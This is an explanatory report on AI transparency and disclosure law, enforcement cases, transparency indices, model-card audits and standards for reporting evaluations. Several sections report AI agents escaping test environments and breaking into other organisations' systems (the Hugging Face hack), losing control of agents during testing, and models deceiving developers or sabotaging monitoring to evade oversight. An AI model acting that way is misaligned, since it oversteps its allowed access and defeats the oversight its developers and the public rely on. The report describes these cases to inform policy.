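| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

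In Illinois, incident reports go to the attorney general as well as the emergency agency, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* adds that only the attorney general can enforce the law.

### What the public sees and what only officials see

The EU requires developers to disclose more information than California does, but most of it goes to the AI Office rather than the public. California requires developers to publish more about safety, but to disclose very little about how they made their models.

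| Information | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | AI Office; public summary only where necessary | Public |
| Risk tests before release | AI Office; public summary only where necessary | Public summary |
| Training data | Public summary; more detail for authorities | SB 53 requires nothing; a separate law requires publication |
| Computation used in training | Authorities | SB 53 requires nothing |
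| Serious incidents | Authorities | Office of Emergency Services; anonymous totals in a yearly report |

There are good reasons to keep some of this confidential. A detailed account of how a model got past its safeguards could help someone repeat it, and a company may report more candidly if its competitors will not read the report. California's legislature exempted incident reports from the state's public records law, arguing that publishing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. It also exempted the internal-use summaries and reports from employees. Developers may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details from the documents they publish, as long as they describe what they removed and why, and keep the original for five years.

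Journalists and researchers cannot do much with California's incident reports. The Office of Emergency Services must produce its first yearly report by January 2027, using only anonymised and aggregated information. There are so few frontier developers that almost any specific detail could identify the company involved, so the Office may have to leave out the information outsiders need. Officials can pass individual reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but the law doesn't require them to. New York will share reports between agencies and plans to publish a yearly report from 2028.

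Some developers object even to limited publication. In December 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block California's separate training-data law, which requires developers of generative AI to reveal what their datasets contain. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company's argument that such data are "valuable precisely because they are not public". This argument is stronger against publishing a list of datasets than against publishing a summary of safety tests, because a competitor can copy a good choice of data but gains little from learning that a model failed a biology test.

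### Which models does the threshold cover?

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. That is below SB 53's threshold, so the law seems not to cover most of the models from one of the leading developers.

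Whether SB 53 covers a Claude model depends on which operations Kaplan counted. The law adds together the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes the developer makes to an earlier model. (Reinforcement learning is training in which the model tries a task many times and the developer's program rewards success.) Suppose the original run takes 7 × 10²⁵ operations and reinforcement learning takes another 4 × 10²⁵. Each is below the threshold of 10²⁶, but the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the law covers the model. It also covers any later version the developer makes by training that model further, however little computation the update needs. If Kaplan's figures leave out some of this later training, the law covers more Claude models than the figures suggest.

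If Kaplan counted everything, the gap is real. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if it had trained, or begun to train, even one model above the threshold. But the requirements for a safety framework, transparency reports and incident reports apply only to frontier models. Anthropic could legally release a very capable model below the threshold without a transparency report, though it published system cards long before any law required them. The law merely encourages developers to report incidents with smaller models. Only the whistleblower protection extends beyond frontier models. It covers employees responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents when they report a catastrophic danger from any of the company's general-purpose models, whatever its size.

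The statute does not mention some other uses of computation that can improve a model, such as having a large model write millions of worked examples and then training a smaller one on them. The EU explicitly counts the computation used to generate such synthetic data, but its lower threshold matters more. A model that took 5 × 10²⁵ operations is at half of California's threshold but five times the EU's, so it would probably need a full risk report in the EU but nothing in California.

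Outsiders cannot easily check whether a model exceeds the computation threshold, because SB 53 does not require developers to publish how much computation they used. Kaplan wrote that public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high. By January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition, and it must consider whether outsiders could verify that a model is covered. A threshold based on what a model can do would fit the law's purpose better, but a company would not know whether the law applied until it had tested the model, and it would have a reason to run weak tests.

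### The hack that nobody had to report

Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 fell below the reporting threshold in SB 53, its AI safety law. OpenAI announced the break-in voluntarily.

The definition of a critical safety incident explains why. Loss of control or theft of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but that means a disaster on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion. The remaining category comes closest to applying because it requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Reasonable people could disagree about whether hundreds of agents escaping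 from a test environment met that description, and the law leaves the first judgement to the developer.

In August OpenAI asked California to widen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. OpenAI wants developers to monitor frontier models during training and testing for serious incidents, defined as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). This would cover a repeat of the Hugging Face attack, but would not obviously cover an agent that sabotaged its own developer's monitoring without touching anyone else's systems.

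In *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, Merken and Scarcella (2026) found no general duty in the United States to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. Companies listed on the stock market must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal data. These rules may not apply when a developer sees alarming behaviour in a test.

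Another problem is that California's 15-day deadline starts only when the developer discovers the incident. The state's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack on Hugging Face only when Hugging Face told it, days later. A shorter deadline would not have helped, because a company that monitors its models poorly finds fewer incidents to report.

### How much should the law require?

In *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), 13 researchers writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, defend California's general approach. They argue that governments that act too early may lock in rules that don't work, while those that wait may act too late. California's answer is to let companies design their own safety practices, check what they disclose, and use the evidence to write later rules.

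So far California has trusted developers much more than it has verified what they say. The state can punish a false statement, but SB 53 gives it no power to test a model, and the legislature removed the audit requirement from the bill. Ziosi and the other authors want California to strengthen independent evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. One of the authors has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives the reports, and an adviser to the project has moved to OpenAI. Such moves are unsurprising in a small field, but they mean that the people assessing the law are close to those who have to apply it.

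The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) would require much less. It has proposed a short "model facts" label with basic details such as who built a model, when they released it and what it is for. As an investor in AI start-ups, the firm has an interest in keeping compliance cheap. But a small company could fill in the label within an hour, and a reader could compare 20 models in a few minutes. California already requires something similar from its smaller frontier developers. However, the label cannot reveal dangerous capabilities, because a model that can plan a cyberattack may have the same release date, languages and intended uses as one that cannot.

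Congress could override state laws but has not agreed on a replacement. Several bills, including H.R. 8094, would affect disclosure, but Merken and Scarcella found in September 2026 that no federal law was aimed specifically at developers of highly capable AI. One proposal would make companies report a model's attempts to evade human oversight, before any harm occurs. Another would impose a "duty of care" and let the commerce secretary demand evidence that a company is taking precautions. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and it allows the state to accept a federal incident-reporting scheme at least as strict as its own.

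### Enforcement so far

The most important American case appears to rest on older laws rather than the new disclosure laws. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both much older than SB 53. A public nuisance is, roughly, something that endangers or obstructs the community as a whole, and states have brought public nuisance claims against polluters and opioid manufacturers.

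These older laws give the state remedies that SB 53's penalty clause does not. The attorney general wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the allegedly risky ones, as Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. For a company of OpenAI's size, either remedy could matter far more than a $1 million fine.

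OpenAI's public statements are central to the case. The complaint alleges that the company assured customers and the public that it tested models under strict control and constant oversight, while it missed or ignored signs that its agents had already escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered the state's subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. OpenAI told Boone that every major AI lab faces the same problem and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack.

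If the allegations are right, the state learned more from a subpoena than from all of SB 53's reporting channels, though it still did not learn enough. The case also shows that a voluntary safety claim can carry legal risk, because consumer law applies to voluntary statements as well as required ones. At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users, including children.

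The US Federal Trade Commission is relying on similar powers. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. The agency can act against unfair or deceptive practices in any industry. Merken and Scarcella explain that such practices could include hiding a known security weakness or making inaccurate claims about safeguards. A subpoena only demands information, and the agency has not accused either company of breaking the law.

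Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December 2026. Both companies have disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers doubt the AI Act applies, because it excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. But the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the Commission could argue that a test stops being purely internal once the agents are on the open internet.

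## How much do developers disclose in practice?

The most detailed evidence comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard that researchers from Stanford and other American universities have published since 2023. A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many uses, so the Index covers language models and a few image generators. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), graded 13 companies. It was published in December 2025, before the EU could fine developers of these models and before SB 53 took effect, so the scores mostly reflect what companies chose to disclose.

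### How the Index works

The Index has 100 indicators, each scored one or zero. Of these, 34 cover what went into the model, such as data, computation and money; 30 cover the model itself, including its capabilities, risks and release; and 36 cover what happens afterwards, such as who uses the model and how the company enforces its rules. All indicators count equally, so a company gets as much credit for disclosing how much water it used in training as for publishing the results of its risk tests.

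Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies and asked each for a report addressing all 100 indicators for its flagship model. Seven agreed. The researchers wrote the reports themselves for six others that they considered too important to leave out, including Anthropic, xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. They searched public documents by hand and with an AI agent. On average, the agent found relevant information that the researchers had overlooked on 13 indicators per company, and missed information that they had found on eight. "Not disclosed" can therefore mean that nobody found the disclosure. The agent also returned material that looked relevant but wasn't, so experts still had to check everything it found.

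Two researchers then separately scored each company on every indicator. They agreed 89% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. All 13 companies received their provisional scores and initially had a week to respond, though many went on to email and meet with the researchers. On average, a company clarified, corrected or added to its answers on 19 indicators and gained almost ten points. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19 points. These gains are large relative to the final average of 41, and Wan and colleagues accept that the scores depend considerably on how much effort a company puts into the exercise.

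### How the graders scored one indicator

The first indicator covers how the developer acquired its training data. To earn the point, the developer must make clear which methods it used, such as taking existing public datasets, crawling the web, reusing data from its own products, buying licences, paying people to create data, or generating data with other models.

Stanford CRFM, the research centre that publishes the Index, gives OpenAI's answer for its model o3 in the *OpenAI Transparency Report*. OpenAI repeated a sentence from the system card, stating that it trained the model on "diverse datasets", including public information from the internet, information from partners, and information that users, trainers and researchers "provide or generate". The graders gave this no points because the exact methods were unclear. The word "including" means the list may be incomplete, and OpenAI does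 not say there whether other models generated some of the data. OpenAI used the same phrase for GPT-6 Astra.

In Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, IBM earned the point by listing four ways it obtained data: public datasets, web crawling, licensing and generating data with models. The answer is no longer than OpenAI's, but a reader can tell which methods IBM used and which it did not.

A point does not always mean that a company revealed much, though. On another indicator, payment for licensed data, IBM disclosed that it paid three suppliers a licence fee and that its contract with a fourth prohibited it from discussing the terms. The rules accept this, so IBM earned the point. It earned five more by explaining that it had not trained on its customers' data or commissioned new data from people. Customers would want to know both things, but a company that pays thousands of people to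 write training examples would have to disclose their instructions, pay and working conditions to earn the points that IBM got for saying it had no such workers.

### Who scored well

| Company | Model | Who wrote the first report | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | Company | 95 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | Company | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | Company | 66 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | Researchers | 46 |
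| Google | Gemini 2.5 | Company | 41 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | Company | 39 |
| OpenAI | o3 | Company | 35 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | Researchers | 32 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Company | 31 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | Researchers | 26 |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | Researchers | 18 |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | Researchers | 14 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | Researchers | 14 |

The mean score is 40.7, and only five companies score above it, Google just slightly. Without the top three companies, the mean falls to 30.

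The top three all sell mainly to other businesses, and none of them makes the most capable models. IBM estimated that it trained one of its Granite models with 5.66 × 10²³ operations, about half a percent of the threshold in SB 53, and spent around $10 million on it. IBM's score shows that a company can disclose almost everything about a modest model. Wan and colleagues found that the models thought to have used the most computation came from the developers that disclosed least about their computation.

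Wan and colleagues suggest that companies selling to businesses have more reason to be open, because a business that builds a product on a model takes on some of the model's risks and wants reassurance. But this group contains only four companies, and the fourth, Amazon, scored 39.

All four also wrote their own reports, which helps a company's score. The seven companies that did so averaged 54, against 25 for the six that did not. A company can include unpublished facts in its report that researchers could not find by searching, such as how it organises the teams that build the model. The method doesn't explain the whole difference, because the companies that wrote reports also scored higher on six indicators that depend on something already public, such as a change log. They averaged 4.6 points on these, against 3.5 for the others.

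Some developers release a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so that anyone can download and run the model. The five that did this for their flagship model averaged 50 points, compared with 35 for the other eight. But IBM and AI21 Labs account for the whole difference. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are much more influential, averaged 30. Someone who downloads the weights can test the model, but cannot tell from them what data it was trained on or how many people use it. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the detailed account of training data called for by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source.

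### What companies keep to themselves

| Topic | Average share of points earned |
|---|---|
| Size, languages and subjects of the training data | 15% |
| How people use the model | 25% |
| Computation, energy and water used in training | 26% |
| Who uses the model, and its benefits | 29% |
| How the company acquired its data | 31% |
| Risks | 32% |
| Capabilities | 40% |
| Release | 69% |
| Rules on acceptable use | 69% |
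| Safeguards for products built on the model | 75% |

Eight of the 13 companies scored zero on the first topic. Buyers can use this information. An online shop with Vietnamese customers, for instance, could learn from IBM's report that about 80% of the documents in its non-code data were in English, and that Vietnamese was not among the 12 languages IBM kept. The shop would then know to test the model in Vietnamese before buying it. It could not get comparable information from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

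Ten companies disclosed none of the key facts about the environmental impact of training. Twelve published test results showing what their models could do, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results at the same time as the model. None adequately disclosed contamination, the overlap between training data and test items.

Every company published its terms of use, a change log and a list of permitted and prohibited uses. These documents also help the developer. Terms of use can protect it in court, and a change log makes the product easier to build on. Publishing good capability results also attracts customers. Disclosing training data, however, can be expensive. Several developers face copyright lawsuits, and Anthropic settled one for $1.5 billion. Google told the Index that exact figures for computation, combined with other details,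 could reveal trade secrets and help attackers reverse-engineer its models.

Wan and colleagues argue that these pressures cannot explain most of the variation, since IBM earned all 34 points for inputs while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. They conclude that disclosure depends largely on how much priority a company gives it. Their argument is only partly convincing, because the companies face different pressures. IBM sells to cautious businesses and advertises its models as free of the legal problems that come with pirated data, so listing its sources helps it sell, while a similar list from a competitor might help someone sue that company. IBM's score shows that full disclosure is technically possible, but not that OpenAI could do the same without greater legal or commercial risk.

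The EU's public summary of training data should reduce some of this secrecy. Wan and colleagues aligned their indicators with the Commission's template and expect the summaries to raise scores in future editions. (Rishi Bommasani, who leads the Index, also helped to write the EU's Code of Practice.) But a developer could follow the template and still miss some points on the Index. For example, the Index requires the size of the training data to one significant figure, while the template requires only a broad range.

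### Has transparency declined?

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 and then fell to 41. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), an article by four of the researchers, presents the fall as its main finding but mentions that the criteria changed. Three things changed between editions.

| Edition | Companies | Indicators | Evidence | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
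| October 2023 | 10 | Original 100 | Researchers searched public sources | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Same 100 | Companies wrote reports | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new | 7 company reports, 6 by researchers | 41 |

The first two editions used the same indicators, but in 2024 companies could publish new information in their reports, and each did so for about 17 indicators on average. This accounts for much of the rise. The public gained from the new information, although some of it was only a company explaining that it had not used human workers to create data.

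In 2025 the questions became harder. Under the old rules, a company could earn a point by describing its model's capabilities in terms as vague as "text generation". Now it has to list the capabilities that it specifically trained the model to have. A company that published the same information under both sets of rules could therefore lose points.

The change in which companies were scored matters even more. Nine companies appear in both the 2024 and 2025 editions, and their average fell by only five or six points, while the overall average fell by 17. The rest of the fall came from replacing five companies that had averaged more than 60 with four that averaged 21.5. Among the nine, IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while Meta lost 29 and Mistral 37. For the six companies in all three editions, the average rose from 36 in 2023 to 43 in 2025. The new questions affect both comparisons, so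 neither gives a reliable trend.

It is safer to compare one company's answers to the same question over time, and such comparisons show that three companies disclosed less about their newer models. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed that it had used 1.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training data, but in 2025 it gave no figure. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing supplier in 2024 and named no supplier in 2025. Meta had previously given the type and number of chips it trained on, but for Llama 4 it gave only the type. Wan and colleagues chose these cases as examples, so the cases do not show how common such reductions in disclosure were.

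The share of contacted companies that agreed to write a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company said its team was too busy, and another said it did not consider itself an AI developer. The researchers score a company that declines only if they write its report themselves, so the average leaves out some companies that might have lowered it.

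### What ordinary model cards contain

The Index covers a few large companies, but thousands of smaller developers and hobbyists also release models, mostly through the website Hugging Face. The largest audit of their documentation, *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), covered all 74,970 models on the site in October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. Only 32,111, or 43%, had a model card, but those models accounted for about 90% of downloads.

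Liang and colleagues used a program that searched each card for keywords to determine which sections its author had filled in.

| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15% | 47% |
| Citation | 14% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2% | 9% |

Five in six model card authors included no section on limitations or evaluation. Authors who reported test results usually gave a single figure for the whole test set, rather than the separate results for different groups that Mitchell and colleagues had asked for. The average card was 191 words long, compared with 521 for the most downloaded models.

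A keyword search counts a section as filled in even if it contains only one vague sentence, and may miss a good discussion that uses unusual words. These rates are therefore rough estimates, though the gap between 74% and 17% is too large for these errors to explain.

Few model cards had a section on environmental impact, and about 85% of those sections came from automatic tools that build a model and write part of its card at the same time. When the software records a fact during training, the developer doesn't have to spend time documenting it. Limitations would be harder to record automatically because somebody has to discover them first. Liang and colleagues also wrote new cards for 42 models to see whether more people would download them.

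### A cheaper audit with language models

Three years later, *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) found that cards were still hard to compare. They used 947 different section titles, and information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of them. In a sample of 100 cards from Hugging Face, more than 90% described the model's architecture, the metrics used to test it and its computing requirements. About 65% mentioned safety tests, often superficially.

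Mamirov and colleagues also scored 50 models automatically. For each topic, a program searched the web for public documents, and three language models classified the information by majority vote as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. Unlike the Index, the Atlas weights topics differently, with safety tests worth 25% of the score, critical risks such as weapons and cyberattacks 20%, and training data 15%. The whole exercise cost less than $3, so a regulator or journalist could repeat it every week.

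The largest gaps were in deception, hallucination (a model stating false things as if they were true) and child safety. Out of 200 possible points in each category, four for each of the 50 models, the models lost 148 for deception, 124 for hallucination and 116 for child safety. A parent choosing a chatbot for a child would probably care more about child safety than about almost anything in the table of technical details.

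The Atlas gives several leading developers about 80%, including xAI, which came joint last in the Index with 14 out of 100. The Index scored Grok 3 and included many questions about data, computation and use, whereas the Atlas used documents for the later Grok 4.1, which concentrate on refusals and misuse, topics the Atlas weights heavily. Some of the difference could also be error. Mamirov and colleagues do not report comparing the language models' judgements with human experts', and experts often had to correct the agent that Wan and colleagues used. The Atlas also describes its method inconsistently, referring to 23 subtopics but listing 36. Its ranking of topics is more believable than any single company's score.

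### Disclosure as something a buyer can score

*MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) compares 39 models for use in German public administration. Its benchmark scores each provider's transparency alongside hallucination, energy use, alignment with German constitutional values, and performance on office tasks such as summarizing documents. The researchers, who work for the Berlin company Bundesdruckerei, had noticed that public authorities often chose a model because of media coverage or its country of origin.

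This lets buyers consider disclosure before they spend money. An authority can, for example, accept slightly worse summaries from a company that explains where its data came from. Authorities have to make such choices because no model came first on every criterion. They also have to work around missing information, as Dalerci and colleagues did when they estimated the models' energy use themselves and checked how reliable the estimates were.

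### Where the audits agree

In all three audits of documents and companies, developers disclosed technical facts and capabilities more readily than limits and dangers. Liang and colleagues found this among hobbyists in 2022, and Wan and colleagues found it among large companies in 2025. This pattern is unlikely to result from one team's choice of questions, because the three teams used different criteria and methods.

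Training was the best-documented subject on Hugging Face and among the worst-documented in the Index, but the "training" sections on Hugging Face often contained only settings, such as how many examples the model processed at a time. Only a third of the training sections described the data, so about a quarter of all the cards did. Large companies may also have more to lose by describing their training data.

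None of the audits checked whether the disclosures were true. The graders gave IBM a point for publishing a computation figure and explaining how it calculated it. OpenAI's health scores for GPT-6 Astra were wrong for three weeks after release, and an audit during that time would have counted them as disclosed.

The audits also provide little evidence of whether a disclosure is useful. The stricter indicators in the 2025 Index and the Atlas's distinction between "detailed" and "mentioned" help filter out empty statements, but a precise answer can still be uninformative. IBM earned its point for risk results partly by reporting that a Granite model scored 0.81 on leaking personal information, where a higher score is better. A hospital deciding whether to give the model access to patient records would need to know how often it leaks names and whether 0.81 is good enough.

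## Can an outsider check a reported evaluation result?

In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its model o3 scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to identify what went wrong in laboratory experiments. The older o1 also scored 59%, so o3 seemed no better. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models in the format it recommends, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%.

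Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) explain in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that the difference lies mainly in the answer format. OpenAI had asked the models to pick one correct answer to each question, while SecureBio's format requires them to find every correct answer. In OpenAI's easier format, both models may already have been near the highest score the test could usefully measure. OpenAI also used an early version of the test with slightly different questions. OpenAI stated which format it used, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation, but few readers would have realised that the format could hide the improvement.

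### What a reader needs to know

| Detail | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Model version | An early copy may be weaker than the model the developer released |
| Prompt | Worked examples, or an instruction to reason first, can raise the score |
| Sampling settings | "Temperature" controls how random the answers are, and a length limit can cut an answer short |
| Tools | A model with web access can look up the answer |
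| Number of attempts | More attempts give the model more chances to succeed |
| Scoring rule | The model may need one correct answer or all of them |
| Number of questions | Luck has more influence on a short test |
| Who ran the test | A developer benefits from a good result |
| Safeguards | A refusal may count as a wrong answer |

The number of attempts can greatly change a score. A model that solves a problem 30% of the time has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.7¹⁰), and a developer could truthfully report either figure. A short test also gives an imprecise score. If a model gets about 60% on 33 questions, its true rate could easily be anywhere from 43% to 77%.

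Someone who wants to repeat the test also needs the questions and access to the same version of the model. For tests of dangerous abilities, outsiders often have neither. They may still be able to judge whether the developer's conclusion follows from the result if the developer describes the test well enough.

### A checklist for chemical and biological tests

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out what a description of an evaluation should contain. They consulted 23 experts, some of them at AI companies, and chose 28 criteria in six groups: the threat the test relates to, how the test was built and graded, how the testers got the model's best performance, how the model performed, how people or other models performed, and what the developer concluded. A report earns one point for each criterion it fully satisfies and half a point for each one where it meets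 only a stated minimum.

The most demanding criteria concern the link between a score and a conclusion. For full credit, a developer must state which scores would indicate that the model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and whether it chose those scores before running the test. In one of STREAM's invented examples, a developer sets a threshold of 60%, about what a science undergraduate would score, and registers it with an outside body before the test. A lower score would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert laboratory skills, and a higher one would lead to more tests.

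All the information has to be in one document. A developer gets no credit for human expert scores that a benchmark's makers published if it left them out of its report. It can withhold dangerous details without losing points if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and that body confirms this in the report.

STREAM grades only the reporting, so a developer could earn full marks for describing a worthless test. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the score to judge whether a model is safe. The first version also covers only benchmarks, and not experiments that measure how much a model helps real people with a task.

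Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, which left 23 to compare. At least one report partly met 16 of them, but no single test met that many. The best-documented test for o3 at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, compared with 11 of 23 for Opus 4 and five of 19 for Gemini.

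Google compared Gemini only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it had become dangerous. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications. Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The comparison was not entirely fair, because the experts took a harder format of the virology test than Gemini did.

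None of the three reports included a sample question. This matters most for private tests, such as the 33 questions about biological weapons that Anthropic gave Opus 4. Readers could not tell whether these required the model to recall facts or to plan an attack. Publishing the whole test could spoil it, because later models might train on the questions, but publishing one question with the sensitive parts blacked out would carry little risk. The reports also did not specify what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion, a gap Mowshowitz also criticised in Anthropic's biology tests of Mythos 5.2.

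All three of these researchers helped write STREAM. The companies published their reports before it existed, so the low marks don't show that developers ignored the standard. More recent system cards may score higher.

### Results with and without safeguards

Suppose a model knows the answers to 80% of a set of dangerous questions but refuses to answer 70% of them, whether it knows the answer or not. If the testers count refusals as wrong answers, it scores 24%. A model that tries every question but knows very little could get the same score. The difference matters if somebody bypasses the first model's refusals or steals its weights.

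STREAM requires developers to disclose which safeguards were active. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that developers should publish results showing both what the model can do without safeguards and how often it helps with dangerous requests when they are on. Together, the two results lead to different decisions about release.

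| | Reliably refuses dangerous requests | Often helps with them |
|---|---|---|
| **Lacks dangerous abilities** | Probably safe to release, even as downloadable weights | Probably safe for now, but the safeguards need work before the next model |
| **Has dangerous abilities** | May be safe as a controlled online service if the weights are secure | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

Bowen and colleagues tried this on four models available at the time. To estimate ability, they used about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that were harmless enough for the models to answer. To measure willingness, they had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open requests and kept the 39 that a safety filter classified as unsafe. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o answered 70–75% of the chemistry questions correctly, compared with 55% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 45% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4o complied with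 half of the unsafe requests, and the other three models complied with 10–15%.

If a score of 60% on the chemistry questions counts as dangerous, GPT-4o falls in the worst category and o1 might be safe as a controlled service. If the threshold is 80%, none of the four models counts as having dangerous abilities. Bowen and colleagues offer these results as illustrations rather than safety verdicts. That is sensible, because nobody has established where the threshold should be, and 10–15% of 39 requests is only about four to six requests.

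Few companies in early 2025 published test results both with and without safeguards. Of the six developers in the survey by Bowen and colleagues, only OpenAI compared the two in detail, in its system card for o1. Google tested Gemini 1.5 for dangerous abilities only with safeguards on. Anthropic used a "low-refusal" version of Claude without explaining how often it still refused. Meta published a single sentence about its chemical and biological tests on Llama 3.1, without specifying whether the safeguards were on.

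The case for publishing test results on both a model's dangerous capabilities and its refusals is much stronger when the developer relies on its safeguards, as OpenAI does with GPT-6 Astra, because readers then need to know what would happen if the safeguards failed. A developer whose model cannot help build a weapon might object that this is reason enough to release it, and that its refusal rate hardly matters. Bowen and colleagues reply that the refusal rate is still useful for planning, because it shows whether the same safeguards would protect a more capable successor.

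Outsiders usually can't check a result measured on a model without safeguards. Bowen and colleagues found that independent evaluators mostly tested versions with safeguards, probably because developers did not give them the others. A copy that never refuses is also dangerous to keep, so Bowen and colleagues propose giving government agencies access under strict security.

### Who ran the test, and on what terms

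When an outside group runs a test, readers also need to know whether it had enough time and whether the developer chose and paid it. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that every evaluation report include such details. An audit card covers who the evaluators were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how they were selected and paid, and who reviewed their work. Evaluators must also justify their choices and state their assumptions and the limits of their findings.

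Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on each of these points, giving zero for no information, one for a little and two for a full account. The reports averaged 1.25 on what the evaluators tested, 0.35 on access, and 0.15 on selection and payment, where 17 of the 20 scored zero. Those 17 included all seven reports from outside evaluators, such as METR and the UK's AI Safety Institute. The omission is more worrying in these reports than in a developer's report on its own model, where readers can guess who paid. It also matters more now that some evaluators are embedded in the companies they assess.

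A business choosing a model may want a shorter document. In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) designed a one-page summary that lists the languages tested and the benchmark, scoring rule and prompt type for each result, with space for safety tests and outside risk assessments. They filled in cards for existing models from the developers' own reports. The card for one version of OLMo 2 lists English as the only language tested, while the card for a version of Qwen3 lists 63 languages, including Vietnamese. An online shop with Vietnamese customers could quickly rule out the first model, but would still need to know how well the second performed in Vietnamese.

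Much of the Qwen3 card is blank. Dhar and colleagues found no stated scoring rule for six of its 11 capability benchmarks, and no safety tests or outside risk assessments.

### How Evaluation Cards work

The largest attempt to organise this information has a confusingly similar name, *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes a website, run by a coalition of researchers called EvalEval, that collects published test results and shows readers what is missing from each. Software gathers the information from other sources, so developers do not have to fill in a form.

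The site gives every score an address with up to five levels. If someone writes that GPT-5 scored 99.4% on "MATH", for example, a reader can trace the claim as follows:

| Level | Meaning | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Family | Related benchmarks | MATH |
| Composite | A collection that presents several benchmarks together | Artificial Analysis |
| Benchmark | One test with its own questions | MATH-500 |
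| Split | Part of a benchmark | Advanced mathematics |
| Metric | The scoring rule | Accuracy |

This keeps readers from comparing a score on algebra with a score on the whole test, or the share of problems a model solved on the first attempt with the share it solved within ten attempts.

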